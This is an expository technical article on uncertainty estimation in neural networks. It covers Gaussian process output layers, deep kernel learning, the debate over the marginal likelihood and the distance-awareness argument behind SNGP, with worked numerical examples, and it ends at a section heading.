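# Spectral-normalized neural Gaussian processes and Gaussian process output layers for neural networks

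## Background: confidence, distance and Gaussian processes

A spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) is a neural network classifier whose last layer is an approximate Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that attaches a variance to each prediction. With suitable settings, that variance grows as an input moves away from the training data. SNGP also caps the weights of the earlier layers (spectral normalization) so that different inputs remain different when they reach the last layer. Researchers at Google introduced the method in 2020, and Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) described it in full in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*. They wanted a single network that could signal, in one pass, that an input is unlike its training data. In medical diagnosis or autonomous driving, such a signal lets a person take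 over before the network's answer does harm.

### Softmax confidence far from the data

An ordinary classifier has two parts. Its hidden layers turn an input $x$ into a list of numbers $h(x)$, the features. Its output layer then computes one score per class, the logit, as a weighted sum of the features, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{\exp(w_k^\top h(x))}{\sum_j \exp(w_j^\top h(x))}$$

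People usually read the largest of these probabilities as the network's confidence.

Suppose a network has two features, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and has learned the logits $h_1$ for class A and $-h_1$ for class B. The probability of A is then $1/(1+e^{-2h_1})$, and the decision boundary is the line $h_1 = 0$. Suppose also that all the training examples of A lie near (1, 0) and all those of B lie near (−1, 0). The network gives A a probability of 0.88 at (1, 0) and 0.99995 at (5, 0), which is well beyond every training example. The probability is the same at (5, 40) because the logits do not depend on $h_2$. For any two-class layer of this kind, the confidence at a distance $d$ from the boundary is $1/(1+e^{-\lVert w_A-w_B\rVert d})$. The training data helped to place the boundary, but this formula does not include the positions of the training examples.

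*An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* (2023) quantifies how confidence relates to distance from a decision boundary for a vision transformer, an image classifier with 768 features. Any input within 0.42 of a boundary in feature space gets a confidence of at most 60%, and any input at least 5.07 away gets at least 90%. Both bounds hold inside and outside the region that the training data span.

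Hidden layers alone do not prevent overconfidence far from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for networks built from ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged), confidence tends to 1 along almost every direction out of the origin. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear, up to a constant, within each. As an input is multiplied by larger and larger factors, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. The gap between the top logit and the others then grows linearly with the factor, so the softmax confidence approaches 1. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common fix for overconfidence, slows this growth but does not stop it.

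Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until their networks reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). Most of the scaled inputs are no longer valid images, since pixel values have a maximum, and the theorem strictly applies only to unbounded inputs. But networks can also be overconfident on valid images. The CIFAR-10 network had a mean confidence of 0.95 on its own test images and 0.80 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, none of which belongs to any of its ten classes.

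Deep networks do better here than the theorem might suggest, though. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) reports that plain softmax confidence scores between 75% and 99% AUROC (defined below) at telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones, where guessing scores 50%. A new output layer therefore has to beat a baseline well above chance, and purpose-built methods typically add only 1 to 5 points. Pearce and colleagues explain the result by saying that a deep network filters for the patterns that distinguish its classes. An unrelated image contains few of those patterns, so its features tend to be small or oddly combined, and small features give small logits and low confidence. This tendency is not guaranteed, and Pearce and colleagues tested it only on unrelated datasets.

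### Missing data and noisy labels

A probability of 0.5 can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Pearce and colleagues give the example of a digit classifier shown a scrawl halfway between a 1 and a 7. More training would not resolve the ambiguity, because people who write that shape sometimes mean a 1 and sometimes a 7. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which can also come from noisy labels. If the same classifier is shown a picture of a shirt, it should report epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of relevant data and would decrease with more data.

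A softmax output layer can learn aleatoric uncertainty directly, because the training set contains ambiguous digits with conflicting labels and the loss is lower when the model spreads probability across the plausible labels. Nothing in the training set encourages it to do this for shirts. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, regard the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty as a modelling convention. The same variability may count as aleatoric under one choice of model and features and as epistemic under another. For example, a blurred digit is irreducibly ambiguous to a model that has only the image, but much less so to one that also has the rest of the postcode.

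### The Gaussian process

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions. Pick any finite list of inputs, and the function's values at those inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution. Two ingredients fix the process, a mean function (usually zero) and a kernel $k(x,x')$, which gives the covariance between the function's values at $x$ and $x'$. The kernel that matters most here is the radial basis function or RBF kernel,

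$$k(x,x') = \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x-x'\rVert^2\right),$$

which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they separate. Before any data arrive, this prior gives the function a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 everywhere.

Now suppose there are $N$ training inputs with observed values $y$, each carrying Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma_n^2$. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, the standard textbook, derive the posterior at a new input $x_*$ in their chapter *Regression*:

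$$\text{mean} = k_*^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad \text{variance} = k(x_*,x_*) - k_*^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} k_*$$

Here $K$ is the $N \times N$ matrix of kernel values between training inputs, and $k_*$ is the vector of kernel values between $x_*$ and each training input. The variance is the prior variance minus a term for how much the training data reduce uncertainty about the function at $x_*$.

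For example, with one training point at 0 and a noise variance of 0.1, $K+\sigma_n^2 I$ is 1.1, $k_*$ is $e^{-x^2/2}$, and the variance at $x$ is $1 - e^{-x^2}/1.1$. If the observed value is 1, the posterior is as follows.

| Distance from the training point | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.9999 |

Three units from the observed point, the process has returned to its prior, as though there were no data. Changing the observed value from 1 to −5 changes the means but not the variances, because $y$ does not appear in the variance formula. Liu and colleagues use the term "distance awareness" for the general property that uncertainty rises with distance from the training data.

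The example also shows the two kinds of uncertainty separately. After $n$ observations of the function at 0, the variance there is $0.1/(n+0.1)$, which is 0.09 for one observation and about 0.01 for ten. This variance is epistemic. The predictive variance for a new noisy observation at 0 also includes the noise variance of 0.1, which does not shrink with more observations.

Whether a point counts as far from the data depends on the kernel's length-scale, which divides each distance in the kernel formula. Increasing the length-scale from 1 to 3 lowers the variance at $x=3$ from nearly 1 to 0.67. A badly chosen length-scale therefore makes the model either uncertain close to its data or confident much too far from it.

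In classification, the observations are class labels, so the noise is not Gaussian and the posterior has no closed form. The usual approach is to model the logits with a Gaussian process and approximate the posterior.

Computation and memory are more basic obstacles. The formulas require solving linear systems in an $N \times N$ matrix, and the standard method (Cholesky factorization) takes about $N^3/6$ operations, so doubling the data multiplies the work by eight. Memory grows as $N^2$ (*Lightweight Gaussian Process Inference in C++ on Metal and CUDA*, 2026). For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the matrix has 2.5 billion entries. Rasmussen and Williams had this problem with 44,484 measurements from a robot arm, so they used an approximation built from 4,096 of them.

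This limit has since risen considerably. *Turbocharging Gaussian Process Inference with Approximate Sketch-and-Project* (2025) puts the practical limit of the direct method at roughly 10,000 points and reports that iterative solvers running on several graphics processors have reached about a million. *gp2Scale* (2025) reaches 10 million with kernels that are exactly zero for most pairs of points, but it needs more computing power than approximate methods. An exact GP is still inconvenient as the last layer of a network, because each training step changes the features and therefore every entry of $K$. SNGP and its relatives all use approximations, which SNGP builds from a fixed set of random cosine functions.

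### Which distance?

An RBF kernel on raw pixels can treat two images as far apart even when they look the same to a person. For example, a 32 by 32 grey-scale image might have vertical stripes one pixel wide, alternately black (0) and white (1). Shifting the stripes sideways by one pixel leaves the picture looking the same but flips all 1,024 pixels, so the Euclidean distance between the two images is 32, the largest possible for images of that size. A blank mid-grey image (0.5 everywhere) is 16 from either. A GP on pixels, trained on the original stripes, would therefore be more uncertain about the shifted stripes than about the blank image.

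Liu and colleagues make a similar point about language: a useful distance between sentences should reflect differences in meaning rather than the number of word edits. They also note that GPs with common kernels generalize poorly on high-dimensional inputs. A natural solution is to apply the kernel to the features $h(x)$, in the hope that the trained network has already arranged its inputs by what matters.

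A network may need very little information about its input to do its training task. For example, a network that learns to tell bananas from limes needs only colour, so it can discard shape, texture and size. A photograph of a yellow taxi then gets the same features as a banana, which is called feature collapse. A GP on those features places the taxi at distance zero from a training example and gives it a low variance (0.09 in the one-point example). The GP is working correctly, but the features no longer contain the information it would need to tell the taxi from a banana.

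Some theory suggests that ordinary training pushes in this direction. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) proves a theorem about an idealized learner that keeps everything relevant to the label and as little else as possible. If all its training inputs come from a single domain, such as chest X-rays, its features contain no information about the domain, so they cannot be used to detect that a later input is not an X-ray. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reviews a related effect, neural collapse, in which the features of each class contract to a single point and the points for $C$ classes span only $C-1$ dimensions. Real networks do not reach either extreme exactly.

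Pearce and colleagues tried to measure how much of the error in detecting unfamiliar inputs comes from the features and how much from the softmax layer. They trained a standard image network (ResNet-18) on each of five datasets in turn and used the other four as unfamiliar inputs. Softmax scores averaged 88.4% AUROC. A density model fitted to the same features, which scores an input only by whether it lands where training inputs landed, averaged 92.6%. They attributed the 4.2-point difference to the softmax layer and the remaining 7.4 points to overlap, meaning unfamiliar inputs whose features coincide with those of familiar ones. The split varied a lot, with overlap accounting for 17.5 points and the softmax layer for 2.0 on CIFAR-100 (photographs in a hundred classes), compared with 1.5 and 9.7 on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). An imperfect density model would inflate the share for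 overlap, so 7.4 is best read as an upper estimate. Even so, a better output layer alone probably cannot recover most of the loss on these benchmarks.

Constraining the hidden layers is one way to reduce the remaining overlap. Pearce and colleagues thought it more promising to start from a network already trained on a large and varied collection of images. Their pre-trained networks had almost no overlap left, but the test was easy because its datasets, which included satellite images, pets and flowers, look very different from one another.

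### Measures and tests

Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. Among predictions made with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) computes by sorting $n$ predictions into bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ by confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

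Suppose 80 of 100 predictions have an average confidence of 0.95 and are right 85% of the time, and the other 20 have a confidence of 0.60 and are right 65% of the time. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.09.

Liu and colleagues point out a flaw in ECE. With two equally common classes, a model that ignores its input and always answers "50%" has an ECE of zero. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. A network can have a low ECE without any special method. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some families of image classifier were both highly accurate and well calibrated, so the choice of baseline network matters when judging a reported improvement.

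Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is harder to lower without improving the predicted probabilities. It is the average of $-\log p(y\mid x)$, where $p(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gave to the correct label. The loss on an example is 0.92 if the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.4, and 4.6 if that probability is 0.01. NLL is a proper scoring rule because only the true probabilities minimize its expected value. It depends on both accuracy and calibration, so a drop in NLL does not by itself show which of them improved.

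To test how well a model detects unfamiliar inputs, researchers measure how well an uncertainty score separates test inputs that resemble the training data from out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a source or class absent from training. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. AUPR is the area under the curve of precision (the share of flagged inputs that are OOD) against recall (the share of OOD inputs that are flagged). Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 whatever the mix of inputs, but an AUPR equal to the proportion of OOD inputs in the test. That proportion is about 0.72 when the CIFAR-10 test set is paired with the larger SVHN test set and 0.5 when it is paired with CIFAR-100, so AUPR figures for different pairs of datasets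 are not directly comparable.

One standard test uses corrupted versions of the test set (CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C), which add noise, blur and other corruptions at increasing severity. The correct labels stay the same, so accuracy and calibration can be measured as the images get worse. Far-OOD tests use inputs that look nothing like the training data, such as house numbers for a network trained on CIFAR-10. Near-OOD tests use inputs that resemble the training data. CIFAR-100 is the common choice for a CIFAR-10 network, and it includes pickup trucks, which are similar to the trucks in CIFAR-10. Softmax confidence does not always detect far-OOD inputs better than near-OOD inputs, though one would expect it to. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues scored an AUROC of 0.850 on house numbers and 0.856 on CIFAR-100.

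Deep ensembles are one of two other methods regularly used for comparison. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, commonly five, trained independently from different random starting weights. Gillis and Trappenberg describe it as the de facto gold standard for uncertainty in deep learning, at five times the computation of a single network.

Monte Carlo dropout runs one network several times on the same input, switching off a random fraction of its hidden units each time, and averages the results. It needs no training beyond ordinary training with dropout, but it generally does worse than an ensemble when the test data differ from the training data.

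Neither ensembles nor Monte Carlo dropout explicitly measures distance from the training data. TensorFlow's tutorial *Uncertainty-aware Deep Learning with SNGP* illustrates this with a toy problem that has two crescent-shaped classes and a third cluster held out of training. A plain network confidently assigns the third cluster to one of the two classes. Averaging over ten networks, or over ten dropout passes, blurs the boundary between the crescents but does not make uncertainty rise with distance from them.

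## Before 2020: Gaussian processes on learned features

Researchers were applying kernels to network features well before SNGP. In *Using Deep Belief Nets to Learn Covariance Kernels for Gaussian Processes* (2007), Salakhutdinov and Hinton used this approach to predict the angle of a rotated face from a small grey-scale image. They had 12,000 training images of 30 people, used angle labels for only 1,000 of the images, and tested on ten other people. They first trained a three-layer network on all 12,000 images without labels, so that its features captured the main patterns in the pictures. Then they fitted a GP with an RBF kernel to the labelled images, using the features as inputs. The root mean squared error was 11.2 degrees, compared with 16.3 for a GP on raw pixels.

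Training the network through the GP cut the error to 6.4 degrees. The GP's likelihood depends on the features, and the features depend on the network's weights, so ordinary backpropagation can adjust those weights to raise the likelihood. But every adjustment required an exact GP calculation, whose computation time grows with the cube of the number of labelled examples, and this ruled out large labelled datasets.

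### A Bayesian linear last layer

The cheapest way to avoid the cubic cost is to leave the trained features alone and be Bayesian only about the output weights. Snoek, Rippel and colleagues (2015), in *Scalable Bayesian Optimization Using Deep Neural Networks*, did this for Bayesian optimization, which uses a model's mean and variance to choose the next expensive experiment to run. They trained a network in the usual way, then replaced its output layer with a Bayesian linear regression on its $D$ features $\phi(x)$. The predictive variance is

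$$\phi(x)^\top\left(\beta\,\Phi^\top\Phi + \alpha I\right)^{-1}\phi(x) + \frac{1}{\beta},$$

where $\Phi$ is the $N \times D$ matrix of training features, $1/\alpha$ is the prior variance of each output weight and $1/\beta$ is the noise variance. The matrix to invert is $D \times D$, with $D$ around 50 in their network, so the cost grows only linearly with the number of observations. The model is equivalent to a GP with the linear kernel $\phi(x)^\top\phi(x')/\alpha$. Snoek and colleagues also tried training the features jointly with the Bayesian layer. The results were similar, so they kept the cheaper procedure.

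With a linear kernel, the variance depends on the size and direction of the feature vector, so it may not reflect distance from the data. Snoek and colleagues found that ReLU features, which have no upper limit, could produce extremely large variances, so they switched to tanh units, whose outputs stay between −1 and 1.

For classification, that growth in variance is partly useful. In 2020 Agustinus Kristiadi, Matthias Hein and Philipp Hennig proved that, for two-class ReLU networks, a Gaussian distribution over the last layer's weights alone is enough to stop confidence from approaching 1 as an input grows. Far from the origin, scaling the input by a factor $t$ makes the mean logit grow like $t$, as in a plain ReLU network, and its variance like $t^2$. Averaging over the uncertain weights roughly divides the mean logit by $\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}$, where $v$ is the variance. This divisor also grows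 like $t$, so the ratio approaches a constant.

Suppose the logit has mean $2t$ and variance $t^2$. At $t=10$ the plain network's confidence differs from 1 by about two parts in a billion, while the Bayesian layer gives 0.959. The Bayesian layer's confidence never exceeds 0.961, however large $t$ becomes. This fixes the failure that Hein and colleagues had proved for plain ReLU networks, but 96% is still high for an input unlike anything in the training set. A two-class GP with a zero mean and an RBF kernel would give such an input 50%.

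### Training the network and the kernel together

To use an RBF kernel and fit the features to it, one needs an objective that covers both. The usual choice is the marginal likelihood, the probability density that the GP prior gives to the observed training labels:

$$\log p(y) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\left|K+\sigma_n^2 I\right| \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,y^\top\left(K+\sigma_n^2 I\right)^{-1}y \;-\; \tfrac{N}{2}\log 2\pi$$

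The first term is a complexity penalty, since a prior that allows many different functions has a covariance matrix with a large determinant and spreads its probability thinly over those functions. The second term measures data fit. With a plain RBF kernel, maximizing this expression sets only a few numbers, such as the length-scale and the noise variance. If the kernel acts on a network's features, maximizing the expression also sets every weight in the network.

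Calandra, Peters and colleagues (2014), in *Manifold Gaussian Processes for Regression*, tested learned features on a step function from 0 to 1, which an RBF kernel fits badly because it assumes smoothness. A GP on the raw input had a test error of 0.58. When they added a small network with two output features beneath the GP and trained both together, the error fell to 0.02. The network had learned to place inputs on either side of the jump far apart, so the GP only had to fit a smooth function of the features. They also saw overfitting. Where training points near the jump were sparse, the model could misplace the jump slightly, which they attributed to using a single fixed mapping with no uncertainty.

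In *Deep Kernel Learning*, Wilson, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2015) gave the approach its usual name and scaled it to a dataset of two million examples. They trained a network with the squared-error loss, fitted a GP to its features, and then trained both together by maximizing the marginal likelihood. The combination matched or beat the same network alone on all 16 regression datasets they tried. Their fast approximation worked best with at most five feature dimensions, so their networks produced only two features. They also argued that the marginal likelihood calibrates the model's complexity automatically, "without the need for regularization or cross-validation", a claim that later work disputed.

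### Inducing points

Classifying images requires an approximation that handles more features and non-Gaussian labels. Michalis Titsias introduced the standard approximation in 2009, and James Hensman and colleagues extended it to large-scale classification in 2015. It summarizes the $N$ training examples with a much smaller number $m$ of inducing points $Z$. These points need not come from the training set, and in a network they usually lie in feature space.

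Let $u$ be the function's unknown values at the inducing points. Under the GP prior, knowing $u$ would give a Gaussian prediction at any other input. Since $u$ is not known, the method approximates its posterior by a Gaussian $q(u)$ with mean $\mu$ and covariance $S$, both learned. Averaging the prediction over $q(u)$ gives, at an input $x$,

$$\text{mean} = k_Z^\top K_{ZZ}^{-1}\mu, \qquad \text{variance} = k(x,x) - k_Z^\top K_{ZZ}^{-1}\left(K_{ZZ}-S\right)K_{ZZ}^{-1}k_Z,$$

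where $K_{ZZ}$ holds the kernel values between inducing points and $k_Z$ those between $x$ and each of them.

In the one-point example from the previous section, a single inducing point at 0 with $\mu = 0.91$ and $S = 0.09$ gives the same variance as the exact GP. At distance $x$, that variance is $1 - 0.91e^{-x^2}$, or 0.67 at distance 1 and 0.98 at distance 2. A single inducing point with a smaller $S$ would still be enough if there were a thousand training points at 0 instead of one.

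To learn $\mu$, $S$ and $Z$, the method maximizes a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood, known as the evidence lower bound or ELBO:

$$\log p(y) \;\ge\; \sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(y_i \mid f(x_i))\right] \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\left(q(u)\,\|\,p(u)\right)$$

The sum is the data-fit term, which is high when functions drawn from the approximate posterior predict the training labels well. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the complexity penalty and measures how far $q(u)$ has moved from the prior $p(u)$. When the kernel is fixed, the gap between the two sides shrinks as the approximation approaches the true posterior, so moving the inducing points to raise the bound can only improve the approximation. Training the kernel or the network to raise the bound may not improve the approximation, because it also changes the left-hand side.

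For regression, the best $q(u)$ has a closed form. *Distributional Gaussian Processes Layers for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) gives the bound that results from using it:

$$\log \mathcal{N}\left(y \mid 0,\, Q+\sigma_n^2 I\right) - \frac{1}{2\sigma_n^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(K-Q), \qquad Q = K_{XZ}K_{ZZ}^{-1}K_{ZX}$$

Here $K_{XZ}$ contains the kernel values between training inputs and inducing points, and $K_{ZX}$ is its transpose. The trace is the sum of the prior variances that would remain at the training inputs if $u$ were known exactly. If every training input has an inducing point, the trace is zero and the bound is exact.

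The largest matrix to invert is now $m \times m$, and the number of operations falls from order $N^3$ to order $m^2N$. For 50,000 images and 100 inducing points, that is 500 million operations instead of 125 trillion, ignoring constant factors. The version with an explicit $q(u)$ can also be trained on small random batches, much as any other neural network is. Its data-fit term is a sum over examples, so each batch gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient.

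### Two classifiers: SV-DKL and GPDNN

Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2016), in *Stochastic Variational Deep Kernel Learning* (SV-DKL), built the first of two influential classifiers on this bound. The network produces as many features as there are classes, and each feature has its own one-dimensional GP. A matrix mixes the GP outputs linearly to give the logits, and a softmax turns those into probabilities. The inducing points lie on a regular grid, which makes the matrix operations very fast. This is feasible because each GP takes a single feature, so its grid is a set of evenly spaced points on a line. A grid over 25 features, with ten positions along each, would need $10^{25}$ points.

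Wilson and colleagues first trained each network with an ordinary softmax, then trained the whole model jointly. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 75.9% to 77.0% with a simple convolutional network, and from 90.1% to 91.0% with a stronger one. On 5.9 million flight records, accuracy at predicting delays rose from 77.3% to 78.1%, while training time increased from about half an hour to four hours. The predicted probabilities improved less on images than the accuracies might suggest. On CIFAR-10 with the simple network, the negative log-likelihood fell only from 0.738 to 0.734.

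Bradshaw, Matthews and Ghahramani (2017), in *Adversarial Examples, Uncertainty, and Transfer Testing Robustness*, used a model called GPDNN, which has one GP per class and gives each GP the whole feature vector as input. The inducing points can be placed anywhere, which is more flexible than a grid but requires much more computation as their number grows. According to van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, GPDNN reduced the features to 25 dimensions, which increased the risk of feature collapse. On CIFAR-10, Bradshaw and colleagues could not train the model from random starting weights, so they trained with an ordinary softmax output for 225 or 300 passes through the data before switching to the GP.

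Bradshaw and colleagues tested how GPDNN behaves away from the training data, mostly with adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a classifier. A strong attack on 1,000 handwritten digits failed to fool GPDNN in 381 cases. They also tested GPDNN on images altered to fool an ordinary network. As the alterations grew, GPDNN's class probabilities became nearly uniform, as they should in a distance-aware model.

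The evidence for GPDNN's robustness is weaker than the evidence for its uncertainty estimates. GPDNN made more errors on images designed against the other network than on images designed against itself. An attack that uses a model's own gradients should normally be stronger, so GPDNN's gradients may have been of little use to the attacker. A deeper ordinary network had about the same error rate as GPDNN on the images transferred from the other network.

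### Why joint training can spoil the uncertainty

Neither SV-DKL nor GPDNN constrains where the network places its features. When van Amersfoort and colleagues later tested an unconstrained SV-DKL, it separated CIFAR-10 images from photos of house numbers no better than chance. The training objective may be part of the problem, as Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021) explained for regression in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*.

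Write the kernel matrix as $K = \sigma_f^2\hat K$, where $\sigma_f^2$ is a learned overall scale (the signal variance) and $\hat K$ has ones on its diagonal. Write the noise variance as $\sigma_f^2 s$. Setting the derivative of the log marginal likelihood with respect to $\sigma_f^2$ to zero gives

$$\sigma_f^2 = \frac{1}{N}\,y^\top(\hat K + sI)^{-1}y.$$

Substituting this back makes the data-fit term exactly $-N/2$, whatever the kernel and whatever the labels. In Ober and colleagues' test problem with 200 points, the data-fit term did settle near −100 in every run. Any remaining difference between two trained models must therefore lie in the complexity penalty,

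$$\tfrac{N}{2}\log\sigma_f^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\log|\hat K + sI|.$$

Ober and colleagues argued that $\sigma_f^2$ can be reduced only a little, so a flexible network mainly reduces the log-determinant, which it can do by making the training points highly correlated.

Two training points are enough to see how this works. If their features are a distance $d$ apart, their correlation is $\rho = e^{-d^2/2}$, and

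$$\hat K + sI = \begin{pmatrix}1+s & \rho\\ \rho & 1+s\end{pmatrix}, \qquad |\hat K + sI| = (1+s)^2-\rho^2.$$

The determinant shrinks as the points approach each other, and with $s=0$ it reaches zero when they coincide. Van Amersfoort and colleagues describe the cause as collinear features. For an RBF kernel, this must mean features that nearly coincide, because well-separated points on a line still have a large determinant.

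They used this to give an informal proof that the marginal likelihood can grow without limit. With $\sigma_f^2$ at its optimum, if the network maps two inputs to the same features, the log-determinant goes to minus infinity as the learned noise goes to zero. They extended the conclusion to inducing-point models by arguing that, with enough inducing points, the bound closely follows the exact marginal likelihood.

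In *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025) pointed out a gap in this argument. The optimal $\sigma_f^2$ depends on the labels and on $\hat K$, so the term $\frac{N}{2}\log\sigma_f^2$ still measures how well the kernel fits the data. If only the log-determinant mattered, they note, every ordinary GP would learn a very large length-scale and fit almost straight lines.

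In the two-point example, with $\sigma_f^2$ at its best value and constants dropped, the log marginal likelihood is $\frac{1}{2}\log\frac{1+s+\rho}{1+s-\rho}$ if both labels are 1, and the negative of that if they are 1 and −1. The table uses $s = 0.1$.

| Distance between features | Half the log-determinant | Log marginal likelihood, same label | Log marginal likelihood, opposite labels |
|---|---|---|---|
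| 2 | 0.09 | 0.12 | −0.12 |
| 1 | −0.09 | 0.62 | −0.62 |
| 0.5 | −0.42 | 1.10 | −1.10 |
| 0 | −0.78 | 1.52 | −1.52 |

Bringing the points together lowers the log-determinant in both cases, but it raises the marginal likelihood only when the labels agree. So the 2025 reply is right that the objective does not favour merging all the points. But merging the points within each class is still a problem. Suppose all the labels are 1 or −1 and the network maps each class to a single point. Then the matrix $\hat K + sI$ has $N-2$ eigenvalues equal to $s$, while $\sigma_f^2$ stays finite, so the likelihood grows without limit as $s$ goes to zero.

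A model in that state has fitted its training labels perfectly and discarded every difference between members of a class. Nothing in the objective then keeps the features of unfamiliar inputs away from the two points, because the marginal likelihood contains only training inputs and affects unfamiliar ones indirectly. The algebra shows that a GP objective gives no protection against feature collapse, but not that it is worse than a softmax loss, which also tends to contract classes.

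### What the experiments found

Ober and colleagues' experiments do not depend on the disputed step. On a problem with 200 points and one input dimension, a jointly trained deep kernel gave a jagged fit that extrapolated wildly. The same network trained with squared error overfitted less. The learned kernel gave almost every pair of inputs a correlation near 1, and training runs that ended with less correlation also ended with a lower marginal likelihood.

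With images, batch size had a large effect on overfitting. Small batches add noise to the gradients, which tends to limit overfitting. When Ober and colleagues trained a network to predict people's ages from photographs of their faces, raising the batch size from 100 to 200 improved the variational bound from 1.03 to 1.43 per example but lowered the log-likelihood on test images from −4.74 to −10.43. The log-likelihoods are averages of only three runs, with standard errors of 1.35 and 2.94.

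The CIFAR-10 results are less noisy. With batches of 500 and no data augmentation (randomly cropped and flipped copies of the training images), a GP on frozen, pre-trained features had a test log-likelihood of −1.07. Continuing to train the network through the GP improved the bound on the marginal likelihood but lowered the test log-likelihood to −1.45. Both models beat the original softmax network, which scored −2.05. With augmentation, the softmax network reached −0.70 and the frozen-feature GP −0.67, while the jointly trained model did worse than both at −0.84. With batches of 100, joint training did slightly better than the other two. A GP output layer can therefore improve a network's probabilities, but a higher marginal likelihood does not reliably indicate an improvement.

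In their reply, Wilson and colleagues accept that the marginal likelihood can favour models that generalize badly and that deep kernel learning is sensitive to the training procedure. They suggest pre-training, freezing the network or using a modified objective, and point to many successful applications.

Ober and colleagues preferred averaging over many settings of the network's weights to choosing one. On the one-dimensional problem, this eliminated the overfitting. On CIFAR-10 without augmentation, a sampling method that needs less computation gave an ECE of 0.13 and a test log-likelihood of −1.11, only slightly better than the 0.15 and −1.13 of the jointly trained model at its better batch size. A softmax network with the same sampling method had an ECE of 0.18 and a log-likelihood of −1.89.

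Gia-Lac Tran and colleagues had proposed a similar remedy in 2019. As Ober and colleagues recount, Tran's group found that existing combinations of convolutional networks and GPs were poorly calibrated, and used Monte Carlo dropout to account for uncertainty in the network's weights. Their GP used random features, the kind of approximation that SNGP adopted a year later. But dropout and weight sampling both have the disadvantage of needing several passes through the network for each prediction.

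## 2020: the argument for distance awareness and the constraint on the hidden layers

In *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) estimated uncertainty with one network and one forward pass. They argued that good uncertainty estimates depend on how far an input is from the training data, and they constrained the hidden layers so that the features would preserve this distance.

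### A game against nature

Training data come from only part of the input space, called the training domain. For example, a chatbot built to answer questions about the weather learns from questions about the weather, but its users can type anything. Because the data contain no information about how labels depend on inputs outside the domain, predictions there can be arbitrarily wrong.

Liu and colleagues treated this as a two-player game. The model chooses a predicted distribution over labels for every input. Its opponent, which decision theorists call nature, chooses the true distribution. Nature must agree with the training data inside the domain but can do anything outside it. The model tries to make its worst-case expected loss as small as possible, where the loss is a strictly proper scoring rule such as the negative log-likelihood. The solution is

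$$p(y\mid x) = \pi\, p_{\text{in}}(y\mid x) + (1-\pi)\,\frac{1}{K},$$

where $p_{\text{in}}$ is the prediction that the model has learned from its data, $K$ is the number of classes and $\pi$ is the probability that the input is in-domain.

The proof first splits the expected loss into parts from inputs inside and outside the domain. What the model has learned fixes the first part. In the second part, nature can choose separately at every input, so it is enough to solve the game at a single input, where the best prediction is uniform. With the log loss, if the model gives any class a probability below $1/K$, nature can make that class the true one, and the loss then exceeds $\log K$. Only the uniform prediction avoids this. For three classes, its loss is always 1.10, whereas a prediction of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 can have a loss of 3.91.

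Liu and colleagues covered a wider family of scoring rules by using a theorem from Grünwald and Dawid (2004), *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*. Under mild conditions, the prediction with the best worst-case score is the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread out. If the only requirement is that the probabilities sum to 1, that prediction is uniform.

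Suppose a classifier of cats, dogs and rabbits gives a photograph probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and the photograph has a 0.6 probability of being in-domain. The formula gives cat a probability of 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4/3 = 0.67, dog 0.18 and rabbit 0.15. Cat is still the most likely answer, but the prediction is much less confident.

### What the argument establishes

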